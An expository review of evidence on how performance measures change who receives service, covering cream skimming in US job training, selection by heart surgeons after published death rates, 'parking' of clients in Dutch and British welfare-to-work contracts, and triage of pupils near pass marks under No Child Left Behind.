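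Cragg calculated the chances of enrolment for two young men who differed only in how much they had worked since leaving school, one for 10 percent of the time and the other for 60 percent. The table shows how many times as likely the less experienced man was to enrol in states with low unemployment. A strict state is one where a centre had to pass more standards to win an award. Some states also had a formal procedure that let centres plead unexpected difficulties if they had narrowly failed.

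| State's policy | Lenient award rule | Strict award rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| No appeals procedure | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Appeals procedure | 2.9 | 3.3 |

Where centres could not appeal, a strict rule was associated with a modest shift in enrolment towards the more experienced man, as the cream-skimming hypothesis predicts, although the less experienced man was still more than twice as likely to enrol. Where centres could appeal, it was associated with the opposite shift. Perhaps managers took more chances on inexperienced applicants if they could explain a bad year afterwards.

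When unemployment was high, the award rule made little difference, but the less experienced man lost his advantage and was 0.9 times as likely to enrol as the more experienced man. Cragg attributes this to layoffs, which bring more experienced people to the centre and allow it to be choosier. But the change in who applies could produce much of this result even if staff did not choose among applicants.

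There are other reasons for caution. Two of Cragg's measures of incentive strength, including the share of the state's budget set aside for awards, explained little about who enrolled. States with an appeals procedure under JTPA had shown similar enrolment patterns under the earlier programme, which had no performance awards, so the procedure may not fully explain those patterns. Cragg also found no statistically clear change in average selection between the two programmes. I would expect one if the awards had been the main reason for choosing experienced people.

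Evidence on contracts is mixed too. Dickinson and colleagues (1988), cited by Barnow and Smith, found that centres using performance-based contracts served more people from minority groups, and no fewer welfare recipients, women or older workers. But contracts that required a higher wage at placement were associated with serving fewer welfare recipients. This suggests that who gets served may depend more on which results a contract rewards than on whether it rewards results at all.

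### Where people dropped out

Heckman and Smith had data on eligible people who never joined and who lived around four centres, in Corpus Christi (Texas), Fort Wayne (Indiana), Jersey City (New Jersey) and Providence (Rhode Island). Fewer than half of these people had heard of JTPA, even when interviewers used its local name. Among the adult men who had heard of it, only 36 percent realised that they qualified. So only about 12 percent of all the eligible men outside the programme knew that it existed and that they could join.

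People with less than ten years of schooling were more likely than others to be eligible for the programme but less likely to have heard of it, and those who had heard of it were less likely to apply and be accepted. Some of the dropouts missing from Tennessee's programme had therefore probably never met a caseworker. A rule against creaming would not have reached them, though better publicity might have.

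Heckman and Smith also found that men who had just become unemployed were more likely to apply and be accepted than men who had been out of work for over six months. Centres may have been choosing people who were easier to place in jobs, or people who had just lost a job may have been using the training programme as one more way to look for work. The data did not separate applying from being accepted, so they cannot be used to distinguish the two explanations.

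The signs of cream skimming were strongest at the last step, between acceptance and formal enrolment, when a client began to count towards the centre's score. Women and young men with no work experience were much less likely to complete this step, while adults from better-off families were more likely to complete it. Again, staff may not have been the only cause, since JTPA rarely paid trainees an allowance and people with family support could better afford to take a course.

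Comparing overall participation by race can hide differences at the steps people go through to take part. Black people were more likely than white people to take part at these sites, but in three of the four groups studied, their advantage came from being more often eligible and better informed. They were less likely to get through the later steps, where staff had more influence. Heckman and Smith say that administrative discretion may have contributed, but they could not separate it from applicants' own decisions.

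### Two centres that chose differently

Corpus Christi was the only centre in the national randomised study of JTPA with reliable records on all its applicants. In *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996) used those records to compare applicants who were admitted with those who were not. For each applicant, they predicted earnings over the next 18 months and the likely impact of training. According to Barnow and Smith's summary, those admitted had clearly worse earnings prospects than those who were not, and there was weak evidence that they would gain more from training.

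The researchers attributed this to a strong "social worker mentality" among staff, who wanted to help the people in greatest difficulty. If so, caseworkers' own preferences outweighed the awards. But Heckman and Smith note that the most employable applicants may instead have found jobs and left before enrolling. Not knowing how much applicants' own decisions affected enrollment weakens the evidence both for and against cream skimming.

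Carolyn Heinrich found the opposite at a JTPA centre in Cook County, Illinois. From a case study and statistical analysis, she concluded that front-line staff did cream-skim, both when they enrolled people and when they assigned them to services (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith 2011, *Performance Standards and the Potential to Improve Government Performance*). The centre had passed its incentives on to its contractors. Barnow and Smith report that its contracts often set higher targets than the centre faced, so that it could meet its own targets even if a few contractors missed theirs. Caseworkers and managers followed their results throughout the year, and a contractor's record on cost per placement affected whether it got another contract.

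Some suggestive evidence comes from the Workforce Investment Act programme, which replaced JTPA in 2000 and dropped the automatic adjustment for client characteristics. A Department of Labor review two years later found that registrations in one group of states were half the JTPA level. The reviewers suspected that some local areas were registering people according to their chance of success instead of their need. Part of the fall may have been due to the difficulty of starting a new programme, and the review was brief.

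### Published death rates for heart surgery

Heart surgery allows a better test, because researchers can begin with everyone who has had a heart attack, whether or not they sought an operation. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked artery. It later published rates for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania released its first figures in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for recorded risks, but surgeons still had a reason to refuse a patient who seemed frailer than the records suggested.

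Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used national records of elderly patients to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They used hospital spending on each patient in the previous year as a measure of how ill the patient had been. After the two states published report cards on bypass surgery, their bypass patients became healthier relative to those in other states, but their heart-attack patients as a whole did not. A general improvement in health therefore cannot explain the shift, which suggests that sicker patients were becoming less likely to have the operation.

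The same study found that publication improved the matching of patients to hospitals, which should have been a benefit. It also found that the number of operations rose, mainly among healthier patients. Overall, spending increased and health worsened, particularly for sicker patients. The researchers concluded that the reports had done harm, at least in the short run.

Doctors' own accounts are further evidence of selection. Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed cardiologists and surgeons in Pennsylvania for *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*. Fifty-nine percent of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients who needed a bypass, and 63 percent of the surgeons said they were less willing to operate on such patients.

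If surgeons treat race as a sign of risk, selection may also widen racial gaps in treatment. Werner, Asch and Polsky (2005), in *Racial Profiling*, compared heart-attack patients in New York with patients in other states. The gap in bypass surgery between white patients and black and Hispanic patients widened in New York immediately after the first bypass report, but did not change significantly in the other states. Publication did not widen the gap in cardiac catheterisation or angioplasty, which the report did not cover. The gap in bypass surgery later returned to roughly its earlier level. The researchers could not observe why any surgeon refused a patient, but a general worsening in access to heart care would probably have affected the other two procedures too.

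Other researchers credit publication with saving lives. Hannan and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, reported that the risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992. Peterson and colleagues (1998), in *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling on Access to Care and Patient Outcomes in the Elderly*, found that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33 percent among elderly patients in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 percent nationally. They also checked whether patients were being driven out of the state, and found that the share of New Yorkers having the operation elsewhere had fallen from 12.5 to 11.3 percent.

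These results make a wholesale refusal of difficult patients unlikely, and some hospitals may have become safer. But the death rates cover only people who had surgery, so they would also fall if surgeons operated on healthier patients. Adjusting for recorded risks removes only part of this effect. *Statewide Quality Improvement Initiatives and Mortality After Cardiac Surgery* (Ghali and colleagues, 1997) reports a similar decline in Massachusetts, which did not publish such figures at the time. I find the evidence of selection more convincing than the evidence that publication itself reduced deaths, mainly because Dranove and colleagues also followed heart-attack patients who did not have surgery.

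### Addiction treatment in Maine

In the early 1990s, Maine tied its funding of addiction treatment programmes to their measured performance. *Selection Incentives in a Performance-Based Contracting System* (Shen, 2003) examined admissions to outpatient programmes from 1991 to 1995. The providers were non-profit organisations, so a profit motive cannot explain how they responded.

Shen compared clients funded by the state's Office of Substance Abuse, which wrote the new contracts, with clients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The contracts did not cover the Medicaid clients, so they served as a comparison group. The share of clients classed as the most severe users fell by 7 percent among those funded by the office and rose by 2 percent among those on Medicaid. The difference remained after Shen controlled for other client characteristics.

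The comparison is stronger than a simple before-and-after count because a shift in the local drug problem would probably have affected both groups. It does not show what happened to the severe users missing from outpatient care. Some may have gone without treatment. Others may have gone to residential programmes that suited them better, in which case the contracts improved the match between clients and services. Shen interprets the change as selection in response to the financial incentive.

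### When rewards changed who got in

Selection was clearest where the people who decided on admission also had a direct stake in the result. In New York, surgeons' names appeared beside their patients' death rates. In Maine, the organisations that admitted clients also held the performance contracts, and in Cook County the centre made its contractors' livelihoods depend on its targets. In Corpus Christi, by contrast, an award went to the centre as a whole, and caseworkers who wanted to help the most disadvantaged applicants seem to have done so. There are only a handful of cases, so differences in local culture could explain some of this contrast.

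To cream skim, agents also had to see risks in a client that the official adjustment did not fully account for. Surgeons could examine a patient, and job centres knew about work histories that federal officials did not see. In the states Cragg studied that let centres explain a bad result, stricter award rules were not associated with a preference for experienced applicants. Tennessee's centres did not avoid mothers on welfare either, possibly because many states rewarded centres for serving particular groups.

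The size of the reward seems to have mattered less than whom it affected. Cragg found that the share of a state's budget set aside for JTPA awards did little to predict whom centres enrolled, whereas surgeons appear to have changed whom they operated on in response to published figures that carried no payment.

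## Neglecting clients already enrolled: parking

A contractor that cannot turn clients away can still decide which of them to help. *Parking* means giving little or no service to enrolled clients who are unlikely to raise the measure. *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects* (Koning and Heinrich, 2013) treats it as a kind of cream skimming that happens during a programme. The contractor still estimates each new client's chance of finding a job, but uses the estimate to ration its caseworkers' time. In the earlier example, the contractor paid £1,000 per job parked its type B clients by giving them no help.

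Parking can replace cream skimming wherever a government assigns clients to contractors that must accept them. Koning and Heinrich give Australia and Britain as examples. Such rules usually bind the client too. In Britain's Work Programme, most people referred by a jobcentre had to take part or risk losing benefits, and the referral lasted two years. Someone rejected by a training centre can look for help elsewhere, but a parked client may spend those two years attending appointments with a contractor that does not intend to pay for the help they need.

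### Why parking is hard to detect

Governments that pay contractors for job placements keep good records of those placements, but they seldom record how many hours a caseworker gave each client. Outcomes are a poor substitute for that information. A low placement rate among clients with long-term illnesses may reflect their difficulties rather than neglect. These clients would find work less often than healthier ones even if the contractor gave everyone the same help, and perhaps even if it gave the ill clients more.

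Records of contact can also mislead. A client in treatment for addiction may have little use for a weekly meeting about job applications, so an adviser may be sensible to postpone these meetings. But an adviser can satisfy a monthly contact rule by phoning to ask how things are going, and may do nothing else for the client.

Researchers and auditors have therefore relied on indirect methods. They have asked contractors' staff what they do, compared planned spending on different groups, sampled case files and looked for signs of parking in how quickly clients find work. A record of the service each group received, together with an estimate of its effect on that group, would be more convincing, but none of the studies below has both.

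### Dutch contracts that paid only for jobs

From 2002 to 2005, the Dutch benefit administration used private contractors to help unemployed and disabled people back to work. It sorted clients into 18 types, such as unemployed people with good job prospects, and assigned them to contractors in groups that averaged 29 people. When contractors bid for a group, they knew its type, expected size and terms of payment, but not who would be in it. Koning and Heinrich studied about 8,500 of these groups, with about 244,000 clients in total.

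At first, contractors typically received half their fee whatever happened and the other half when a client found a job. A new government wanted to pay only when clients found jobs. Such contracts were almost unknown in 2002, but by 2005 they made up more than half of the total, weighted by the number of clients. The administration set these terms before inviting bids, so contractors could not negotiate them.

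The administration mostly used the new contracts for clients with better prospects, so a simple comparison of placement rates would have overstated the contracts' effect. Koning and Heinrich therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time. If placement rates rose by five percentage points among types of client that moved to the new contracts, and by three among types that did not, the estimated effect of the contracts would be two points. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the new contracts. Allowing the trends to differ barely changed the estimated effect on placements.

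They measured selection in two ways. Contractors could send clients back as unsuitable, and did so with 1 to 3 percent of them. There was no formal limit on returns, but a contractor that returned too many clients risked losing future work. A further 12 to 16 percent never started for other reasons. Some had already found a job, and others did not have a plan approved by the administration. Cream skimming may also have occurred in this second group, because a contractor can discourage people from taking part without formally rejecting them.

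The test for parking was less direct. If a contractor shifts effort from its hardest clients to its easiest, the easiest should find jobs sooner. Because they make up most of the clients who find jobs, the average time to a job among successful clients should fall. This average can also change because a different share of clients finds work. Koning and Heinrich estimated the size of that effect and looked for a fall that the effect did not explain.

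The table gives their estimates of what changed when contractors were paid only for jobs. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Effect of paying only for jobs | All groups | Under 50 clients | 50 or more clients | Unemployed | Disabled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clients sent back (percentage points) | 0.6 | 1.2* | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.4* |
| Other clients who never started (percentage points) | 2.3 | 5.1* | 1.6 | −0.1 | 5.5* |
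| Clients who found a job (percentage points) | 2.1* | −0.1 | 2.7* | 2.8* | 1.2 |
| Clients who found a job lasting over a year (percentage points) | −0.6 | −1.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −2.1 |
| Time taken by those who found a job (approximate percent) | −3 | −9 | −8 | 3 | −19* |

The new contracts helped nearly three more in every hundred unemployed people find work, and there was no sign that contractors were selecting or parking clients. But the extra jobs were on employment contracts of six to twelve months, and the share of clients in longer jobs did not rise.

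Selection increased in small groups and among disabled clients. Koning and Heinrich attribute this to risk. Suppose each client has a 40 percent chance of finding a job. In a group of 100, the share who find one will typically be within about 5 points of 40 percent, but in a group of ten it will typically be within about 15. A contractor with a small group can therefore be less sure that payments for clients who find jobs will cover the cost of those who don't, and has more reason to avoid an expensive client with poor prospects.

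The evidence of parking is narrower than the study's introduction suggests. Koning and Heinrich write there that smaller groups at greater risk of non-payment saw more selection and more parking, but their parking test found nothing statistically clear in groups of under 50 clients or in the sample as a whole. It found a clear effect only among disabled clients. Those who got jobs got them nearly a fifth sooner, but the share who got jobs hardly changed. Koning and Heinrich consider parking a plausible interpretation, but contractors may instead have sped up the clients they could place without reducing service to the rest. The data do not include the service each client received, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

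The study also leaves out the people most likely to suffer. The administration moved only two of the client types defined by a disability to the new contracts to any significant extent, and by far the larger was disabled people with good job prospects. The study therefore doesn't show what a contractor would do for someone with a severe impairment if it was paid only when that person found work.

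In 2007 the administration went back to serving clients with relatively good prospects itself and left the harder-to-place clients to private contractors. Koning and Heinrich thought it should have done the opposite, because paying contractors for job placements had worked best for the clients with better prospects.

### Nine prices in the Work Programme

Britain's Work Programme also used payment by results, in which some or all of the fee depends on measured outcomes. Dutch contractors typically still received about half their fee for clients with serious impairments whatever happened, but the Work Programme made most of the fee depend on results for people with health problems as well. It took nearly two million referrals from June 2011 to March 2017. Jobcentres allocated each client at random to one of two or three main contractors in the area, so those contractors had little scope to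 choose whom to enrol. However, they had almost complete freedom over how they treated clients after enrolment. Officials called this a "black box" approach and hoped it would let contractors tailor their help to each person.

*The Work Programme* (2014), by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, describes how contractors were paid. They received a small fee for enrolling each client, until the government abolished it in 2014. They received the main fee once the client had been in work for a total of three or six months, depending on the type of client, and further fees for every four weeks the client stayed in work. The Department for Work and Pensions expected about 80 percent of payments to depend on outcomes.

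The department knew this might lead to parking. It had been concerned about parking on earlier schemes, and reducing it was one of its four stated aims for the new programme. Its main safeguard was differential payment. It divided clients into nine groups, largely by the benefit they claimed, and offered more for some groups than for others. In the table, Jobseeker's Allowance is a benefit for unemployed people looking for work. Employment and Support Allowance is for people whose illness or disability limits their work, and was replacing the older Incapacity Benefit.

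| Payment group | Most a contractor could earn per client, excluding the enrolment fee |
|---|---:|
| Jobseeker's Allowance, aged 18 to 24 | £3,410 |
| Jobseeker's Allowance, aged 25 and over | £3,995 |
| Jobseeker's Allowance, early entrants | £6,200 |
| Jobseeker's Allowance, formerly on Incapacity Benefit | £6,200 |
| Jobseeker's Allowance, prison leavers | £5,110 |
| Employment and Support Allowance, volunteers | £3,300 |
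| Employment and Support Allowance, new claimants | £5,900 |
| Employment and Support Allowance, formerly on Incapacity Benefit | £13,120 |
| Incapacity Benefit and Income Support | £3,825 |

The other safeguard was a set of minimum service standards, which the department let contractors write for themselves. The 18 main contractors produced 212 of them, and only four contractors set different standards for different groups of clients. The National Audit Office found that the department could not monitor so many standards effectively.

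### What contractors did

Rees, Whitworth and Carter (2014), in *Support for All in the UK Work Programme?*, drew on interviews with people in the industry, including four main contractors and 14 of their subcontractors in two areas. One subcontractor described sorting clients into red, amber and green on the first day. Advisers saw green clients once or twice a week and amber clients about once a fortnight, while a red client might get a phone call once a month. The subcontractor said people avoided the word parking "because it's politically incorrect, but it's happening."

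One provider admitted to some parking and was uncomfortable about it, but felt bound to meet its targets within its budget. Another said that nobody parked people on purpose, and that some clients had to deal with an addiction before anyone could help them find work. Rees and colleagues also heard of advisers who neglected clients because they did not know which specialist subcontractor could help someone with, say, a mental health problem. These advisers kept the client and did little, and paying a higher fee would not fix their lack of knowledge.

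These interviews are the most direct evidence of parking in the programme, because they describe how much attention different clients got. But they come from a small number of organisations, and some of the speakers were subcontractors with reasons to complain about the contractors above them. The department's own early evaluation, which also relied on qualitative research, similarly found evidence suggesting that providers were creaming and parking "despite the differential payments regime", as quoted by Rees and colleagues. Publicly, the department continued to maintain that there was no evidence its safeguards were failing.

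The researchers then compared outcomes across all 40 of the programme's contracts. In every contract, disabled clients were less likely than other clients to find lasting work. Young single parents did worse than other young people in most contracts, but older single parents did somewhat better than other older clients. Rees and colleagues acknowledge that such figures do not prove parking. They argue that well-chosen fees should have produced roughly equal outcomes across the payment groups. That expectation is too strong, because a fee can make it worthwhile to help a person with a serious illness without making that person as likely to find work as a healthy one.

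Spending is better evidence, since contractors control it. The National Audit Office reviewed estimates from 20 contracts. In their bids, contractors planned to spend an average of £1,360 on each new claimant of Employment and Support Allowance. They later cut this by 54 percent, to £630. That was less than the £870 they planned to spend on each jobseeker aged 25 or over, although the higher fees for harder clients were meant to encourage more spending on them.

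Contractors did not save as much elsewhere. They estimated that their total costs had fallen by 12 percent, and the department's forecast of total referrals had fallen by about the same proportion, from 2.4 to 2.1 million. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of contracts, but average spending per client seems to have stayed about the same while spending on this group more than halved.

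Some of the cut may have been reasonable. In late 2012 the department began referring people who were not expected to be ready for work for a year, and contractors told the auditors that group sessions and less frequent contact suited these clients better. Other contractors said they had never based spending on the payment groups, because the groups did not reflect what individuals needed.

The department also had officials check 1,000 case files a month. In the latest check, 46 percent of clients had had no contact with their contractor in the previous two months. But the sample included people who had already left the programme, and the analysis did not separate the payment groups. The National Audit Office concluded that the check was not an effective test for parking. It recommended that the department monitor service standards separately for each payment group and use control groups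 to measure what contractors added.

### Neglect, badly set fees or targets that were too high

The next table gives the audit's figures for jobseekers and for claimants of Employment and Support Allowance. The allowance claimants did worse, even though "lasting work" meant only three months for them and six for the jobseekers.

| | Jobseekers aged 25 and over | New claimants of Employment and Support Allowance |
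|---|---:|---:|
| Found lasting work: contractors' forecast | 42% | 24% |
| Found lasting work: department's forecast | 39% | 22% |
| Found lasting work: department's minimum target | 33% | 22% |
| Found lasting work: clients who had finished the programme | 27% | 11% |
| Contractors' later planned spending per client | £870 | £630 |

The 22 percent target was almost certainly too high. The Department for Work and Pensions' later report, *The Work Programme* (2020), explains that the department estimated how many people in each group would find work without the programme and then added a tenth. A 22 percent target therefore implies that it expected 20 percent to find work without the programme, but only 11 percent did so with it. Unless the programme nearly halved people's chances, the estimate was badly wrong. The department accepted that the target had been too high, and contractors' failure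 to reach it is weak evidence of how hard they tried.

A wrong forecast also leads to a wrong fee. The maximum fee for a new claimant was £5,900. If 22 percent had found lasting work, a contractor could have expected to earn at most £1,298 for each one enrolled, close to the £1,360 that contractors first planned to spend. At 11 percent, it could expect at most £649, close to the £630 they later planned to spend. The equivalent figure for a jobseeker aged 25 or over, at the actual success rate, was £1,079. The maximum fee for new claimants was nearly 50 percent higher than for these jobseekers, but each new claimant was worth about 40 percent less to a contractor. The maximum fee would have had to be about £9,800 to make them worth the same.

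This calculation supports the contractors' complaint that the harder group brought in less money per client. It doesn't show that they were right to cut spending, because a contractor deciding whether to pay for another hour of help should consider how much that hour raises the client's chances of finding work, not the group's average. The contractors may also have partly caused the low success rate, since spending less would have led to fewer jobs, which would have made the group look even less worth spending on.

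Earlier results suggest neglect was not the main reason for the low rate. The National Audit Office estimated that Pathways to Work, a previous programme for people with health problems, would have scored about 12 percent on a comparable measure. The comparison is inexact, and the department had worried about parking on earlier schemes too, so 12 percent may not be what a diligent contractor would have achieved. But the estimate suggests few contractors would have come near 22 percent.

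Even if the fee for each payment group had been right on average, providers would still have had a reason to park some people within the group. Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, used a large household survey to find people who would have fallen into four of the payment groups, which together covered about 90 percent of referrals. They followed 528 of them for about a year and built a statistical model of who found lasting work. About 37 percent of the tenth with the highest predicted chance of finding lasting work did so, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the tenth with the lowest.

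The payment groups captured almost none of this difference, because nearly all the variation in who found lasting work was between people in the same group. One provider told Rees and colleagues about a man on ordinary Jobseeker's Allowance who carried a mirror in his pocket to ward off evil spirits. The fee for him was the same as for any other jobseeker his age. Chris Grayling, then the employment minister, had told a parliamentary committee that the department wanted groups that were "simple to administer" and right on average.

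The study by Carter and Whitworth concerns incentives and did not observe what contractors did. The spread it found is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers appear to have tested their model on the same few hundred people they used to build it. A person's chance of finding work is also different from how much that chance would change with help. Still, contractors that sorted clients by colour were evidently using distinctions that the official groups did not reflect.

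The case that the department set its targets too high and its fees badly is stronger than the case that contractors neglected people, but both explanations can be true. An inflated forecast led to a fee that covered little help, which gave contractors a financial reason to withhold it. Their own accounts and spending plans suggest that many did. Nobody has established how many clients they parked, or how many of those would have found work with more help. The department did not clear the National Audit Office's findings for publication, saying they did not reflect its view of the relevant facts.

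### The official estimate of impact

The Department for Work and Pensions published its own impact assessment in November 2020, three years after referrals ended. It compared people who reached a year of unemployment in early 2017, just before the programme closed, with people who reached it in the following three months. The first group spent an average of 17 more days in work over two years. Only 38 percent of them had joined the programme, so if all the benefit went to those who joined, each gained about 46 days. The department said changes in the job market between the two periods could have shifted this figure by as much as 16 days.

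This is good evidence that the programme helped some people, at least towards its end. But the study covered only jobseekers aged 25 and over, one of the easier groups. The Department for Work and Pensions noted that older research suggested the programme had worked less well for people with health problems and disabilities. Even for the jobseekers, 46 days is an average, which contractors could have produced by helping every client a little or by helping half of them a good deal and parking the rest.

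By September 2019, the programme's contractors had achieved 119 percent of the minimum number of job outcomes that the department required. The department had relaxed the timetable in 2014, but not the total. The 119 percent figure pools every payment group, so good results for jobseekers could make up for poor results among people with disabilities. It therefore does not show on its own that the early targets were reasonable.

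### Australia and the Restart Scheme

Australia has tried to sort clients more finely than Britain, which grouped them by benefit. Carter and Whitworth describe a detailed statistical profile, the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, which from 2009 placed each person in one of four streams with different fees. Clients with the same fee should therefore vary less than they did in Britain. Australia also gave contractors star ratings that took account of how difficult their clients and local job markets were. Yet it has had to reform its system repeatedly, partly in response to parking and partly because people ended up in the wrong group.

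Britain's next large programme for the long-term unemployed, the Restart Scheme, began in England and Wales in June 2021 and offered up to 12 months of support through eight main contractors. According to the National Audit Office's *The Restart scheme for long-term unemployed people* (2022), the department added customer service standards to help prevent contractors from parking harder clients. It also started using tax records to confirm that people had moved into work. Tax records make the job count more reliable, but they don't show what help a client received.

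The Learning and Work Institute's *The Evaluation of the Restart Scheme* (2024), which the department commissioned, drew on 346 interviews with participants, employers and staff, along with 22 observations of the service. It found the scheme generally effective at moving people towards lasting work, though the research was not an impact assessment. Restart was less able to support people with health conditions, as one would expect if contractors were parking them. But it was also less able to support highly skilled people, who are not usually the hardest to place. A standard service that suited neither group would explain both findings.

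*Restart Scheme extension qualitative research* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) draws on interviews with staff at jobcentres and contractors. Among other changes, it examined the written summary that contractors now send to the jobcentre, describing each finishing client's progress and remaining barriers to work. Work Programme contractors had told auditors that they did not produce such reports consistently. A jobcentre adviser who reads that a client's main barrier is untreated back pain, and that the contractor did nothing about it in a year, has some evidence of parking, though a weakness of the summary is that the contractor writes it.

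The department's quantitative evaluation of Restart's impact may provide a better test. In *Restart Scheme* (McGovern, 2025), a written parliamentary answer, the minister said the evaluation was under way and would assess the scheme's effectiveness nationally, but might not support separate conclusions about areas of high unemployment. To be a useful test of parking, it would need to estimate the impact separately for people with health conditions, which the 2020 assessment of the Work Programme did not do.

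## Pass marks and effort aimed at people near them

A job centre's placement rate and a school's pass rate are both averages of ones and zeros. A person either has a job or does not, but a test gives a score on a long scale, so somebody has to choose a pass mark and count each pupil who reaches it as one and the rest as zero. If the pass mark is 50, a pupil who improves from 20 to 45 has learned a great deal but adds nothing to the pass rate, while a pupil who improves from 49 to 50 adds as much as any pupil can.

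### Ten hours of tutoring

Suppose three pupils would score 20, 48 and 80 in a test with a pass mark of 50, and their school has ten hours of tutoring to give. Each hour adds 2 points to the weakest pupil's score, or 1 point to either of the other two scores.

| Use of the ten hours | Scores afterwards | Mean score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No tutoring | 20, 48, 80 | 49.3 | 33% |
| All ten to the weakest | 40, 48, 80 | 56.0 | 33% |
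| Two to the middle pupil, eight to the weakest | 36, 50, 80 | 55.3 | 67% |
| All ten to the middle pupil | 20, 58, 80 | 52.7 | 67% |
| All ten to the strongest | 20, 48, 90 | 52.7 | 33% |

A school judged by its mean score would give all ten hours to the weakest pupil, which would not change the pass rate. A school judged by its pass rate can double it, from one third to two thirds, by giving the middle pupil just two hours. The other eight hours cannot raise the pass rate further, so the school has no incentive under this measure to give them to the weakest pupil, even though doing so would bring its mean almost as high as the first school's.

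In practice the school has a reason to keep tutoring the middle pupil, because scores vary from day to day and a pupil on course for exactly 50 may well fail. More hours make a pass more likely. A real class is also likely to have several pupils just below the pass mark, and tutoring them could use up the remaining time.

The scoring rule therefore decides who is neglected. In this example the mean favours the weakest pupil, so it is wrong to say that averages always work against the people who are furthest behind. A mean favours whoever gains most from an hour, and would favour the strongest pupil if that pupil learned fastest. A pass rate favours whoever an hour is most likely to carry across the line, and moving the line changes who that is. With a pass mark of 40, two of the three pupils would pass without help, and the school could raise its pass rate only by giving all ten hours to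 the weakest. (The same pattern can arise when developers train AI models on tasks marked only right or wrong.)

Whether it is a fault to focus effort on pupils near a pass mark depends on what passing means for them. In England, teenagers who narrowly fail maths at 16 generally have to keep studying it, and many colleges and employers ask for a pass, so a point that lifts a pupil over the pass mark is worth more to them than a point elsewhere. But officials may choose a pass mark only to rate schools, in which case a pupil who crosses it gains no more than one who improves by the same amount further down.

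### No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, made pass rates the main measure of public schools across the United States. According to the magazine Education Next, the law required reading and maths tests in grades 3 to 8 and at least once in high school. States had to rate schools on the results, overall and for key subgroups of pupils. They also had to impose sanctions on schools that missed statewide targets for the share of pupils who were "proficient". Each state chose its own tests and decided what score counted as proficient.

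The law aimed to have every pupil proficient by 2014. A school trying to meet that deadline would have had to start early with its weakest pupils, since they had the furthest to go. But the state rated the school every year, and a head teacher worried about the next rating had more to gain from helping pupils who could pass that spring. In 2015, Congress replaced the law with one that gave states more freedom to count pupils' progress.

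Texas had rated schools in a similar way since the 1990s. Education Next reports that local newspapers published the ratings in full-page spreads and that a Low-Performing rating could lead to layoffs or closure. The maths test was harder than the reading test, so maths results were almost always what kept a school from a better rating.

### Who gained when the pass rate counted

In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) examined test scores in Chicago after the federal law took effect in 2002 and similar local reforms in 1996. They compared pupils who sat a test when it counted towards their school's rating with earlier pupils who sat the same test when little depended on it. To allow for differences between the two groups, they used each pupil's scores from before the reform to predict how that pupil would have done without it.

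Reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range. Among the pupils with the lowest earlier scores, roughly the bottom fifth, they did not. The evidence on the highest-scoring pupils was mixed. The pass mark was stricter for some grades and years than for others, and Neal and Schanzenbach concluded that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near whichever line applied. This makes it harder to explain the results by supposing that the weakest pupils are simply slower to respond to any reform. (Neal later helped to design an alternative that pays teachers by how their pupils rank against similar pupils.)

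The study measured test scores, not how teachers spent their time, so the shift in attention is an inference. The weakest pupils mostly missed out on gains rather than losing ground, so they may have received as much help as before while the extra effort went to others.

Booher-Jennings (2005) did fieldwork in a Texas primary school for *Below the bubble* and found that teachers were trying to make results look better through what she called "educational triage", after the way medics sort casualties. They sorted pupils into those who would pass anyway, those who might pass with help, and those they thought had little chance, and gave extra help to the middle group, whom they called "bubble kids". Advisers in Britain's Work Programme sorted clients similarly, into red, amber and green lists, but gave most time to those with the best prospects, who were closest to earning the contractor its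 main fee. At the Texas school, the pupils with the best prospects were expected to pass without extra help, so teachers could turn to the next group.

The teachers also paid attention to which pupils' scores would count. Some pupils in special education did not count towards the school's rating, so referring a weak pupil to special education could raise the pass rate without anyone learning more. Evidence from one school cannot establish how common this was, but there were similar signs in Chicago. According to the volume edited by Heckman and colleagues, the economist Brian Jacob found that after the 1996 reforms Chicago schools placed more pupils in special education and held more pupils back a year before they reached the tested grade. The schools also put less effort into science and social studies, where the stakes were lower. Reading and maths scores rose sharply over the same period.

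### Evidence that weak pupils also gained

*Teaching to the rating* (Reback, 2008) tests the incentive most directly, using records of individual Texas pupils in the 1990s. A pupil near the pass mark can affect a school's rating only if the school is also near the boundary between two ratings. Reback therefore calculated how much each pupil's improvement would raise the school's chance of a better rating, then checked whether pupils did better than expected in the years when their scores mattered most.

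Pupils whose own scores were important to the school's rating did better than expected, as the triage account predicts. But low-achieving pupils also did better than expected in maths when many of their classmates' scores were important to the rating, even though their own scores might matter little. Relatively high-achieving pupils did not share in this gain. Reback suggests that schools responded partly with broad changes in teaching or resources and partly with help for particular pupils. A school that reorganises its maths lessons to get the borderline pupils through may slow down or return to basic topics. Unlike tutoring, which can be limited to chosen pupils, this also helps the weakest pupils in the room, though it does little for the strongest.

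*Status versus Growth* (Ladd and Lauen, 2009) reports results from North Carolina that differ even more from those in Chicago. It followed pupils over ten years in which schools faced pressure from both the federal pass rate and a state measure of pupils' improvement. Pupils below the pass mark gained under both kinds of pressure, more consistently in maths than in reading, and there was little or no sign that schools ignored those far below it. But the pass rate was associated with lower reading scores among high achievers, whose combined losses exceeded the gains at the bottom. The measure of improvement had no such effect.

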